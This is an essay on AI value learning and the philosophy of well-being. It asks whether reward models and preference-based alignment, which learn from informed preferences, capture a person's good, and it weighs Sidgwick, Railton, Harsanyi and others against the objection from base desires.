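# Informed preferences, base desires and the standard of a person's good in AI value learning

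## Learning a person's good from ratings

Value learning is an approach to AI safety in which a system infers what it should promote from human behaviour, ratings or statements, rather than having its goals programmed in. Designers try it mainly because human values look too complicated to write down. Petersen notes in *Machines learning values* (2020) that philosophers cannot agree on how to paraphrase happiness in other abstract terms, let alone in terms a computer could use. Many proposals therefore have the system learn what people want, correct that for ignorance and faulty reasoning, and treat the result as their good, meaning what makes their lives go well for them. Moral philosophers were already debating whether this correction is sufficient long before machines existed that could apply it.

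Suppose a man wants to spend his free time watching staged humiliations. The performers are adults who chose the work, earn good money from it and go home unharmed. He knows how the shows are made, how watching them affects his mood and his friendships, and what else he could do with his evenings, and he still wants to watch them. An assistant offers him programmes each night, records which ones he picks, and soon finds humiliations he likes very much. It has clearly learned something about him, but has it learned his good?

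People who answer no usually think his desire is base, meaning that its object seems unworthy or degrading, even though he is well informed and nobody gets hurt. People who answer yes think nobody has the standing to overrule a well-informed person about how he spends his evenings.

### The value criterion

Petersen sets out a formal version of value learning that shows where this disagreement sits. The design is Nick Bostrom's, adapted from a proposal by Daniel Dewey. The system does not begin with one utility function (a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number for how good it is). It considers many candidates and weighs each by the probability that it is the correct one. The estimated value of a world w is then

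Û(w) = Σ Uᵢ(w) × P(ν(Uᵢ) | w)

where Uᵢ is a candidate utility function and ν(Uᵢ) is the proposition that Uᵢ meets the "value criterion", the background standard that makes a candidate correct.

Suppose the assistant has only two candidates. The first scores an evening by how far the viewer gets what he picks: 10 for humiliations, 4 for dinner with friends. The second scores it by friendship and learning: 1 for humiliations, 8 for dinner. If the assistant gives the first candidate a probability of 80%, humiliations come out at 8.2 and dinner at 4.8. With the probabilities swapped, humiliations come out at 2.8 and dinner at 7.2. (Both sums keep the weights the same in the two worlds, which the full formula does not require.)

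So the system's behaviour depends on the weights, which depend on the criterion. One of Bostrom's example criteria is to realise whatever values he has written down in a sealed envelope. A more practical one, which Petersen associates with inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward function from observed behaviour), is to do what humans would find most rewarding. Under either criterion, the system can revise its estimate of which utility function is right, but not the standard that makes one right. Petersen concludes that the criterion is the system's real final goal.

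One possible criterion for the viewer's good is what he would want if he were fully informed, and another is what is worth his wanting. The same log of evenings supports the first candidate under the informed-wants criterion but may provide very little evidence under the other. The assistant can't choose between these criteria by collecting more logs, because it needs a criterion before it can treat any log as evidence of value.

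Petersen also warns of a bias he calls "thinkful wishing", in which a learner drifts towards goals that are easy to satisfy. This seems a real risk here, since an assistant can within seconds stream a video of someone being humiliated, but can do little to help a user with a friendship.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

Bostrom himself calls the full weighing scheme "wildly computationally intractable". In practice, developers train a reward model on human ratings or comparisons to predict how highly people would rate an output, then use it to train another model. The modern form of this method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which applied it to Atari games and simulated robots.

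Training starts with comparisons. In those first experiments, a person watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked one as better, marked them as equal, or declined to compare them. Pairs the person declined to compare were excluded from the data. With text, the rater compares two answers to the same prompt.

Next comes a model that can output a score. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, r. A choice rule links these scores to the comparisons:

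P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. Christiano and colleagues compare it to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other. If the assistant's reward model gives a humiliation show 2.0 and a nature documentary 0.5, the gap is 1.5, and the model predicts that the viewer will pick the humiliation show with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 82% of the time.

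Training then adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the viewer picks the humiliation, the penalty is about 0.20. If he picks the documentary, it is about 1.70, and training pushes the two scores closer together. If he picked the humiliation nine times in ten and this pair were the only data, the penalty would be smallest when the scores differed by about 2.2, the natural logarithm of nine. Training therefore fits r to how often raters choose one thing over another.

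Finally, the developers train a second model by reinforcement learning to produce outputs that score highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this with GPT-3 at OpenAI, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote demonstrations of good answers and then ranked the model's answers to some 33,000 prompts. The raters preferred the largest resulting model to the original GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. The pairwise rule is still used. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026), for example, applies it to tutors' replies to pupils' mistakes.

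Only the gaps between scores affect the predictions, so scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same predictions as 2.0 and 0.5, and no score marks the point at which a programme becomes worth watching. A viewer who thinks both programmes are bad and picks the less dull one leaves the same record as a viewer who makes the same choice but thinks both are excellent.

The rule is probabilistic, so it can allow for mistakes by treating choices as noisy signs of an underlying preference. Ratings are often inconsistent: in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), two labelers comparing the same pair of summaries agreed only about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trace the rule to a general model of "noisily rational" choice, and object that human departures from rationality are systematic as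 well as noisy. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) notes that giving each option a single score also rules out circular preferences: no set of numbers can make A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. The viewer's desire is neither noisy nor circular. He picks humiliations consistently and for the reasons he gives, so he is close to an ideal subject for this kind of learning. The rule has no term for a fault in what he wants, if there is one.

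Developers have been fairly open about the limit. *Training language models to follow instructions* describes its result as alignment with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the labelers and the researchers, and not with "human values" in any broader sense. An earlier OpenAI paper on the method, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), includes the warning that a good fit to the raters "does not show that those human evaluations capture what we really care about". In the viewer's case the rater is also the person whose good is in question, so the usual worry about contractors judging on behalf of strangers falls away and only the philosophical one is left. (What larger bodies of ratings have shown is a separate, empirical matter.)

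### Three families of theories

Philosophers usually sort accounts of a person's good into three families, following Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984). This sorting has critics. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*, for example, accepts that it is standard but argues for a more expansive one.

On mental-state theories, a person's good depends on what their life is like from the inside. The main example is hedonism, which holds that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Parfit doubts that all pleasures share a single feeling, and describes a variant, preference-hedonism, on which one experience is better for a person than another if the person prefers it. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric, so on this variant the torment was better for him. The viewer does well on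 either version, unless his evenings deprive him of greater pleasures later. John Stuart Mill claimed that some pleasures are higher in quality than others, which might imply that the viewer does less well, but critics have long replied that this is no longer hedonism.

On desire theories, what is best for someone is what would best fulfil their desires, whether or not they feel anything when it happens. If I want not to be deceived, a deception I never discover is still bad for me. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry links the present dominance of these theories to welfare economics, because pleasures are hard to measure but choices can be recorded. Reward modelling is attractive for a similar reason. Few desire theorists count every passing want. Parfit imagines a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for another dose each morning, and that is freely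 available for life. Adding up fulfilled desires would make this addiction a benefit, so he thinks it more plausible to count only desires about one's life, or a part of it, as a whole. Others count only informed preferences, which are what a person would want given accurate relevant information and sound reasoning about means. The viewer's desire can pass both tests, provided he endorses this way of spending his free time and does not merely crave the next episode.

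Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's sample goods include knowledge, the development of one's abilities and the awareness of true beauty, and his sample bads include being deceived and enjoying sadistic pleasure. It isn't obvious that the viewer's pleasure is sadistic, since the performers are willing, but a list theorist can at least consider whether the pleasure itself is bad for the viewer. The deeper disagreement with desire theorists is over why something like deception is bad for me. Desire theorists think it is bad for me because I want not to be deceived, whereas list theorists think I want not to be deceived because it is bad for me. Parfit adds that the first two families, in the versions he discusses, need only facts about what people prefer and would prefer, while the third appeals directly to facts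 about value. It relies on a standard of worth, a test of whether something merits being wanted that does not depend on anyone wanting it. Some philosophers combine the families and require that a thing be both wanted and worth wanting.

What is good for a person is a separate question from what is morally right. Giving to charity may be morally good without benefiting the giver, and a profitable theft may benefit the thief and still be wrong. The viewer case excludes moral wrongs as far as possible by making the performers willing and unharmed, so any remaining objection is about the viewer's own good. A judgment about his good also doesn't settle how anyone should treat him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can hold a very élitist theory of well-being and still support a strict liberal ban on interfering in other people's lives. Someone might therefore think the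 humiliations are bad for the viewer and still think his assistant should keep playing them.

### Six targets for alignment

Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes six things an AI system could align with. The right-hand column applies them to the viewer.

| Target | What the system does | For the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Plays the title he names |
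| Expressed intentions | What the person means it to do | Plays the kind of show he had in mind |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows they prefer | Plays what he tends to pick |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want it to do if rational and informed | Plays humiliations, since he already knows the facts |
| Interest or well-being | What is best for the person, objectively speaking | Depends on what his good is |
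| Values | What it morally ought to do, as defined by the individual or society | Depends on the moral principles chosen |

Gabriel moves down the list by finding faults. Following instructions literally can produce results the person didn't want, as when King Midas was granted his wish that everything he touched turn to gold. Intentions can rest on false beliefs. Revealed preferences, the actual preferences people show in their behaviour, may come from addiction or from having learned to expect little. They are also technically hard to identify, since many different reward functions fit any given stretch of behaviour. Informed preferences are appealing largely because they remove many of these errors.

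They do not, in Gabriel's view, remove all of them. Following Hume, he argues that full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any end whatever, including ends that harm oneself or others. One remedy would be a richer notion of rationality that also rules out worthless ends, but Gabriel finds too little agreement about which ends those are. He turns instead to interests, where he thinks the range of disagreement is relatively narrow, and mentions health, security, nutrition, shelter, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. (His own final preference is for the sixth target, with principles selected by a fair process.)

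The viewer's case gives some reason to doubt that claim of narrow disagreement. He may be healthy, safe, housed, educated and on good terms with his friends, and respect for his autonomy is, if anything, a reason to leave him alone. We can use a list of basic needs to show that an addict or a starving man is badly off, but not to decide how a comfortable man should spend a free evening.

The fourth target, the viewer's informed preferences, may be the same as the fifth, his good. If a person's good is simply what they would want when well informed, an assistant that has correctly learned the viewer's informed preferences has nothing more to learn about his good. If the two can differ, the assistant needs a standard that his preferences do not supply, and its designers have to say where that standard comes from.

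## The view that a person's good is what they would want if well informed

People who identify a person's good with their informed preferences usually begin with the ways actual preferences go wrong, the simplest of which is factual error. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, imagines Ron, who has pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment for him and medicine B would do almost nothing, but Ron thinks B is better and asks for it. If he knew the medical facts, he would want A. A doctor who gives him A is therefore still following Ron's own preferences, and doesn't need a separate theory of what he ought to want.

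Addiction is a harder test, because addicts often know what the drug is doing to them and may have no false belief to correct. Harsanyi asks what the addict himself concludes after careful thought. If he decides he would be better off without the drug, and shows he means it by seeking medical help, then that is his informed preference, even if he keeps giving in to the urge. If he decides after equally careful thought to carry on, Harsanyi says we have to accept that. He applies the same rule to dying patients who depend on painkillers. He also discounts "spurious" preferences, such as a compulsive hand-washer's wish to wash again or a taste that someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable. In these cases reflection seems to matter more than new information.

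Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, mentions adaptation to deprivation among the reasons why people can prefer options that make them worse off. Suppose a woman from a village where girls left school at twelve says she has no wish to study. If she believes that women can't learn mathematics, telling her that they can will help. But if she already knows this, and long ago stopped wanting what she couldn't have, more facts may not change what she wants. She may need a vivid sense of what studying would be like, and versions of the view differ a good deal on whether being well informed includes this.

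### How the main versions correct a desire

In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick starts from Hobbes's claim that a man calls good whatever he desires. The obvious objection is that people often want what they know is bad for them, such as champagne that is sure to make them ill, or revenge when they would gain more from a reconciliation. Sidgwick replies that the bad effects in such cases, "though fore-seen are not fore-felt". The drinker knows he will have a headache tomorrow, but the thought of it is too faint to change what he wants tonight. Even apart from side effects, the thing desired may disappoint when it comes. So a desire shows only an apparent good, and Sidgwick looks instead to what a person would desire given a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what having it would be like.

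Sidgwick sees that never regretting the results of a choice does little to prove that a man chose well, because some ways of living change what people want. A man may come to desire his lesser good more than his greater one, and live until death as a "contented pig". Sidgwick therefore defines a man's good on the whole as what he would now desire and seek if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course open to him and adequately realised them in imagination. This protects someone whom a bad life has not yet changed. It seems to do less for the woman who has already stopped wanting an education, since she would judge the foreseen consequences by the desires she has now.

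Sidgwick calls the ideal element in this definition "entirely interpretable in terms of fact". It requires predicting what someone would want, without judging what is worth wanting. But he thought it closer to common sense to define a person's good as what they would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason, which adds a "dictate of reason". Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, the best-known modern defenders of full-information accounts, relied on the prediction alone.

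Brandt tests desires by "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments. He counts the desires that survive as rational. Loeb (1995) quotes Brandt's summary of the process as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". Repetition matters because people pick up many desires by association, and hearing a fact once may not undo an association. In Harsanyi's example, a pupil has reason to resent a bad teacher, but years later he may also dislike a stranger merely because the stranger has the same accent. He could agree at once that the accent is irrelevant and still dislike the man for months.

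Brandt meant the test to settle practical questions. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor weighing an offer from Los Angeles. Brandt recommends that the professor ask himself whether he would prefer the new post after cognitive psychotherapy. The therapy is supposed to work through information alone, without praise, pressure or anyone else's prestige, so that the resulting preference is still the professor's.

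In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines an improved version of an actual person, A. This improved version, A+, has complete and vivid knowledge of A's constitution, history and circumstances, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and no faults in reasoning about means. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to find himself in A's actual position. This can differ from what A+ wants for himself. A+ has no use for more information, for instance, because he already has all of it, while A may need it badly.

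Railton's example is Lonnie, who is travelling abroad, homesick and unwell, and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, his well-informed counterpart, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, which travellers often fail to notice, and that milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear fluids, but on balance he would want Lonnie to drink them. Lonnie's tastes still count, because they are among the facts that Lonnie-Plus has to consider.

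Railton holds that Lonnie's interest in clear fluids consists in the facts about his body, tastes and surroundings. These facts explain why Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed adviser, would recommend clear fluids, but the recommendation does not make the fluids good for him. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. A physicist who knew all the relevant laws and conditions might give a certain event a probability of one fifth, but her judgment would not make the probability one fifth. Asking what the adviser would recommend is a way of finding out which facts matter, and different facts about another traveller could support different advice.

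Railton accepts the awkward consequence that some people may, because of how they are constituted, need things others find repulsive in order to flourish. He would rather call such things morally or aesthetically bad than deny that they could be part of anyone's good. If the viewer who enjoys staged humiliations is such a person, his adviser may advise him to keep watching.

James Griffin's *Well-Being* (1986) requires less than this. Griffin counts a desire as informed when a person forms it by appreciating what its object is like. Lonnie could meet that condition by learning what milk does to a dehydrated stomach, without knowing everything about his own history and psychology. Griffin also differs from Brandt in emphasizing whether the person understands what they want. A desire that survives repeated exposure to the facts doesn't establish that understanding, since it may survive only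 because it is too ingrained to change.

Harsanyi's own formula appears in his earlier essay *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). He separates a person's "manifest" preferences, which their behaviour shows, from their "true" ones, which they would have if they knew every relevant fact, thought the matter through as carefully as anyone could, and were calm enough to choose well. The last condition covers strong emotions, which can spoil a choice even when the facts are all in. (He also excludes sadism, envy and malice from social utility, but that is a limit on what other people owe someone.)

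### How much correction is enough

These versions differ greatly in how much knowledge they require. Fumagalli sorts preference theories into three kinds. Actual-preference theorists count whatever preferences people have. Informed-preference theorists count those that people can form from accurate information and considered judgment about their options. Ideal-preference theorists count those that people would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, and Fumagalli cites Harsanyi's true preferences as an example. The informed and ideal versions require some consistency as well as information. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should prefer tea to water.

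Fumagalli defends only the informed version. Actual preferences are too often mistaken or inconsistent, and they can change with how someone describes the options. Ideal preferences are those of a being so unlike the person that critics doubt whether its wishes have any authority over that person. Informed preferences are close enough to the person's own to avoid that problem, because information and consistency come in degrees and the amount required can vary with the choice. Someone picking a film needs to know less than someone deciding on an operation. But somebody has to decide how much is enough in each case, and Fumagalli grants that not every set of conditions tracks welfare.

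Several economists object that nobody has a tidy set of informed preferences to uncover. Robert Sugden and his co-authors say the theory assumes an "inner rational agent" trapped inside an error-prone human being, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in this agent. Fumagalli answers with a method from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who work from choices and make no assumption about what lies behind them. They call one option unambiguously better than another if the person never picks the second when the first is available. If a man picks a documentary over a quiz show wherever the two appear on his screen, the documentary is unambiguously better for him. If he picks whichever is at the top, the method doesn't settle which is better, unless one of the choices rests on a clear mistake, such as misreading a title.

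A related objection is that even if informed preferences exist, economists can't reconstruct them, because there are often several ways to resolve a conflict between someone's choices. Fumagalli concedes that pervasive inconsistency may make reconstruction impossible, but he thinks such inconsistency is rare. Researchers can ask hypothetical questions, use eye-tracking to see whether people looked at all the options, and test whether they understood the choice. In experiments, many people want to revise circular choices once they notice them. Where conflict remains, a range may be enough. If a woman will pay £8 for a ticket under one description and £12 under another, an economist can say that its value to her lies between the two.

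These replies help with finding out what someone would want, but they don't settle whether getting it would make that person's life go better. Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson argue that preferring x to y never makes x better for someone, whatever conditions we put on the preference. They treat preferences as evidence of welfare, and think this evidence is reliable when people are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of how to do it. Fumagalli responds that these two conditions often fail, and that it is hard to tell when preferences are good evidence of welfare without some theory of what welfare is.

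That is a fair criticism of Hausman and McPherson, but it does not show that they need the informed-preference theory in particular. Fumagalli argues that satisfying informed preferences plausibly constitutes welfare, that many cases are uncontested, and that every rival theory has contested cases too. But in the uncontested cases the rival theories mostly agree. Everyone thinks Ron should have medicine A, whether because he would want it, because he would suffer less, or because health is good for him. So I think his defence shows that the view survives some familiar attacks, but it does not give much reason to prefer the view to its rivals, and for that we need the more direct arguments.

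### Arguments for the view

The most influential of these is about alienation. If a man has no interest in music, and would have none however well he came to know it, it would be odd to tell him that his life goes better with every symphony he hears. In *Facts and Values*, another paper from 1986, Railton argues that what is intrinsically valuable for a person must connect with what they would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive if they were rational and aware. Philosophers often call this the resonance requirement. A view on which someone's good could fail to engage them in this way would be, he says, "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Informed-preference theories meet the requirement automatically, because on these theories nothing is good for someone unless they would want it, or want themselves to want it, when informed.

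Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, notes that many philosophers think Railton's remark expresses something true, but that there is little consensus on how to understand it. Even if a person's good must be able to engage them, not everything that engages them need be part of their good. The requirement counts against forcing symphonies on the unmusical man, but someone who thinks a thing must be both wanted and worth wanting to be good for a person can also accept it. It therefore doesn't settle whether the viewer's evenings, which engage him very much, are part of his good.

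Railton adds that people sometimes wonder whether something they want is really good for them, usually because they suspect that they know too little or have not thought clearly. Learning that they would still want it with full information would tend to settle the worry, and learning the opposite would make it worse. Lonnie might still crave milk after hearing about his dehydration, but he would probably see the news as a reason not to drink any. The account therefore fits how people already question their desires, at least when they doubt their information or reasoning.

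Another argument for the view is that it explains how people can be wrong about their good without bringing in values that nobody can explain. Railton wants facts about a person's good to exist independently of what anyone believes, and to affect people in ways they can learn from. He compares Lonnie with Tad, another dehydrated traveller, who wants clear fluids and drinks them. Tad perks up while Lonnie stays listless, and the natural explanation is that Tad's wants matched his interests better. Lonnie would still feel ill even if he convinced himself that milk was good for him. Over time, people who act on wants that match their interests tend to get better results, and this can shape what they want later. In *Naturalism and Prescriptivity* (1989), Railton points out that everyday explanations have the same form. For example, we might say that someone swings less between enthusiasm and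 disappointment now that experience has given him a clearer idea of what is good for him.

This argument works well against anyone who thinks that talk of a person's good only expresses taste, but less well against other theories of the good. A hedonist can say that Tad feels better, and an objective-list theorist can say that he is healthier, and either fact explains the difference between the two men. Railton can still claim that his theory assumes less. He needs facts about bodies, circumstances and how desires respond to information, whereas a list theorist must also explain why health, knowledge or friendship is on the list.

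Harsanyi makes this complaint against G. E. Moore, who measured utility by "mental states of intrinsic worth", such as those involved in friendship, science and the appreciation of art. Harsanyi says people want other things as well, so Moore would have to prove that they ought to want only these, and Harsanyi does not see how anyone could. He also finds the criteria for intrinsic worth extremely unclear, and Moore's appeal to special "nonnatural qualities" unconvincing.

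Harsanyi bases this on his principle of "preference autonomy", which holds that the ultimate criterion for what is good or bad for someone can only be "his own wants and his own preferences". He accepts that people want things that are bad for them, but thinks this makes sense only if those wants conflict with their own deeper preferences. Under this principle, people keep final authority over their lives, but a doctor can still tell Ron that he has chosen the wrong medicine. This may be the view's most attractive feature for designers of AI systems, since few of them want to decide for millions of users which pleasures are worthwhile.

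It is less clear whether the correction should stop where Harsanyi stops it. *Utility, Informed Preference, or Happiness*, a reply to him, accepts his reasons for moving from actual to informed preferences but argues that, followed through, they lead to happiness as the thing that ultimately matters. For example, a fully informed person might still give too little weight to their own future welfare, which also seems like a mistake. Harsanyi would reject the conclusion because he thinks people want real achievements and real affection, and would not settle for an illusion they could never detect. He also thinks parents who make sacrifices for their children aim mainly at the children's happiness, not their own.

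### Versions in AI alignment

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) gives the best-known preference-based plan for AI. It rests on three principles. The machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The uncertainty is meant to make the machine safer, because a machine that is uncertain about people's preferences has a reason to ask questions and to let people switch it off.

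The editor Nathan Gardels objected that humanity has no single conception of the good life to align machines with. Russell replied that nobody he knew of in the field was planning to install one. Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI* includes this reply and a passage from Russell's book, which says it is "best to talk about human preferences rather than human values". By value, Russell means only how desirable something is to someone, "from pizza to paradise". He wants machines to predict which life each person would prefer and to account for the uncertainty in those predictions. In principle, there could be a separate model for each of the billions of people on Earth.

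Russell explains preferences with a thought experiment in which someone watches two films, each showing a possible future life in enough detail to count as a virtual experience, and says which life they prefer. This is close to Sidgwick's forecast, which is emotional as well as intellectual. Russell also warns against inferring preferences directly from behaviour. When Lee Sedol played losing moves against the Go program AlphaGo, it would have been wrong to conclude that he wanted to lose. So Russell corrects for ignorance of what a life would be like and for mistakes about means, but he does not correct people's tastes. If the viewer watched both films and still chose the life with the humiliations, Russell's machine would have no grounds for favouring the other one.

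Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) idealises preferences much further. Yudkowsky imagines someone who wants a diamond and picks box A when the diamond is in box B. In one sense, they want box B. He extends this idea to humanity as a whole, proposing that a very powerful AI should act on what we would wish if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were, and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree.

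Knowing more and thinking faster are familiar from Harsanyi and Railton. Becoming more the people we wish we were is different because it uses people's ideals about themselves to correct their other desires. Whether the viewer's taste for humiliation survives the extrapolation might depend on whether he is ashamed of his evenings or content with himself. Growing up together adds the influence of other people, which could change his wishes in almost any way. The proposal still starts from people's existing wishes and ideals. It is also a plan for what an AI should do on behalf of everyone, so the AI might do nothing to promote the viewer's taste if nobody else shared it. This would not show that the taste was bad for him.

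More modest methods try to separate what people want from what they believe. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out the standard model of noisily rational choice, in which the probability of a choice c is proportional to exp(β × E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the utility the person expects from c and β measures how reliably they choose what they expect to be best. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they approach perfect consistency.

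Harsanyi's treatment of Ron can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose Lonnie has an assistant, and he gives a settled stomach a utility of 10 and everything else 0. He thinks milk has an 80% chance of settling his stomach and clear fluids 30%, so he expects a utility of 8 from milk and 3 from clear fluids. With β at 0.5, the model predicts that he will choose milk about 92% of the time. If the assistant assumes that his beliefs are accurate, it will conclude that he likes milk for its own sake. If it allows for his mistake, it can infer that he wants his stomach to settle. It can then use the true chances, say 10% for milk and 90% for clear fluids, and bring him the clear fluids.

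To do this, the assistant has to know what kind of mistake Lonnie is making. Designers can build in a list of known biases, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the list may leave out important ones. Another proposal is to have the system learn people's biases together with their preferences, but the same behaviour fits many combinations of the two. If we reverse the sign of β and of every utility, their product stays the same, and so does every prediction. Lonnie's choices therefore fit a man who wants to get well and usually picks what he thinks will help just as well as they fit a man who wants to stay ill but usually picks what he thinks will make him well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) that even favouring simpler models does not rule out such readings.

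Designers therefore have to make assumptions about how people go wrong. This seems harmless in Lonnie's case, because we can check independently what milk does to a dehydrated traveller. The viewer has made no such mistake about his programmes, so an assistant could correct his choice only if its designers had already decided that wanting to watch humiliations is itself an error.

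## The objection from base desires, and the replies to it

Critics of the informed-preference view think that people like the viewer refute it. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Accurate information and sound reasoning about means can leave any final desire standing, a final desire being one for something for its own sake.
2. Some of the desires left standing have base or worthless objects.
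3. Satisfying those desires does not make the person's life go better.
4. So wanting something when well informed is not sufficient to make it good for the person who wants it.

Gabriel takes Premise 1 from David Hume, who thought it not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Defenders of the informed-preference view tend to accept this premise. Harsanyi describes his own account of motivation as a modified version of Hume's. He thinks that what people want depends heavily on their factual beliefs, but that once all the facts are given, psychological drives, not reason, determine what they want.

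Premise 2 can be true even if such desires are rare. The informed-preference view is an account of what a person's good is, so a single possible case in which someone gets what they would want when informed, and is no better off, would refute it. A designer of assistants worries instead about how many actual users have such desires.

Most of the dispute is about premise 3. Critics sometimes mean that satisfying a base desire adds nothing to a life, and sometimes that it makes the life worse. The conclusion needs only the first of these claims. Critics also say that someone with a silly desire would be better off wanting and doing something more worthwhile, but this is too weak to support the conclusion. A man might do better as a chemist than as a stamp collector even though collecting stamps is good for him.

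### Pointless, base, malicious and self-destructive desires

In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) collects the standard examples and answers them in defence of the simpler theory that satisfying any actual desire is good for the person who has it. Informed-preference theorists can still use much of his reply, because they face the same examples whenever the desire survives correction. The examples differ a good deal in what they can prove.

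In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined a man whose only desire is to count blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. The example illustrates premise 1, because the man has no false beliefs about grass, and if any object of desire is worthless, the number of blades in a lawn is. The example is much weaker evidence for premise 3, because the man enjoys counting. Rawls accepted that counting grass is good for him if his nature is to enjoy this and nothing else, and nobody can change it.

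Warren Quinn imagines a man in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. Quinn argues that this state gives the man no reason to turn on radios. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019), Heathwood applies the point to welfare, arguing that benefits give people reasons, so if the man has no reason to turn on radios, doing so does not benefit him. This is good evidence that satisfying some desires adds nothing to a life. But the lack of benefit may have little to do with the worth of what he wants, since it would be just as odd if the same state drove him to open books of poetry.

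The usual source for examples of base desires is G. E. Moore's attack on hedonism. Moore imagined people who care nothing for beauty or for one another, and who get the greatest possible pleasure from perpetual bestiality. He complained that a hedonist would have to call this heaven. Fred Feldman's *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004) gives a similar example. Porky spends years in a pigsty having sex with pigs and enjoys it enormously. He has no friends and no interesting knowledge, but he never feels bored or lonely and never catches a disease from the pigs. Such examples bear directly on premise 3. Leaving aside any harm to the pigs, Porky harms nobody else, so if something is wrong with his life, it is tempting to think that it is wrong for him.

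Malicious desires are different because they have victims. Feldman also describes a terrorist who hates children, wants above all to see them suffer, and devotes his life to a campaign that succeeds in making them suffer. The example supports premises 1 and 2 well, since a man can understand suffering perfectly and still want more of it. It is poor evidence for premise 3, because people are so appalled by what he does to the children that it is hard to know whether they are judging how well his own life goes.

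Richard Kraut illustrates self-destructive desire with a man who feels guilty about past crimes and punishes himself by taking an arduous, boring and insignificant job, which makes him miserable. Hardly anyone would say the job is good for him, so premise 3 may seem secure here. But a dull job is not base, and any theory that counts misery as bad for a person can explain why this one is bad for him.

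The viewer is closest to Porky, although he has friends and other interests. To show that the worth of an object matters to a person's good, critics therefore need cases like these two or the grass counter, in which the person is informed, enjoys what he does and hurts nobody.

### The desire would not survive, or would do harm later

One reply denies premise 2. Perhaps people who properly understood what else they could do would lose interest in counting grass or watching humiliations. Harsanyi points out that people can come to value for its own sake something they took up as a means, as when an engineering student learns mathematics for his calculations and becomes fascinated by it. The result is often good, but the same process can produce misplaced desires, leading people to centre their lives on money, status or keeping fit, contrary to their own informed preferences. The viewer may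 have started watching because his colleagues talked about the shows at lunch, and kept watching after he changed jobs. If so, remembering this might weaken the habit.

It might also have no effect. The case stipulates that he already knows the relevant facts. How many real viewers would change their minds is an empirical question. A defender could insist that anyone who still likes the humiliations can't have understood them, but would then be using an opinion about the shows to decide who counts as informed.

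Fumagalli instead lists preferences for worthless things among the contested cases, and sets them aside because defenders of informed preferences can consistently take different positions on them. That may keep the theory consistent, but an assistant still has to choose a programme.

In another reply, Heathwood accepts that the desire survives and considers what else happens when someone satisfies it. He distinguishes what is bad in itself for a person from what is bad for them all things considered, meaning that their life as a whole would have gone better without it. In the simple theory he defends, the value of a life is the total intensity of its satisfied desires minus that of its frustrated ones. He counts only desires for things the person wants for their own sake, and only while the person still has those desires.

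Suppose a thirsty man drinks from a river without knowing that it is polluted. Heathwood compares the minutes just after the drink, before any illness begins, with the minutes of thirst the man would otherwise have had. The man is better off with the drink, so quenching his thirst was good in itself, but it was still bad all things considered. If the thirst has an intensity of 5 and the illness frustrates desires that add up to 20, then drinking gives him 5 − 20 = −15 and abstaining gives him −5, so drinking leaves him 10 worse off.

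Heathwood deals with Kraut's self-punisher in a similar way. To be bored is to want to be doing something else, so the man's boring job frustrates his desires all day. His one satisfied desire, to be badly off, can't outweigh these frustrated desires, because if it did, he would not be badly off and the desire would not be satisfied.

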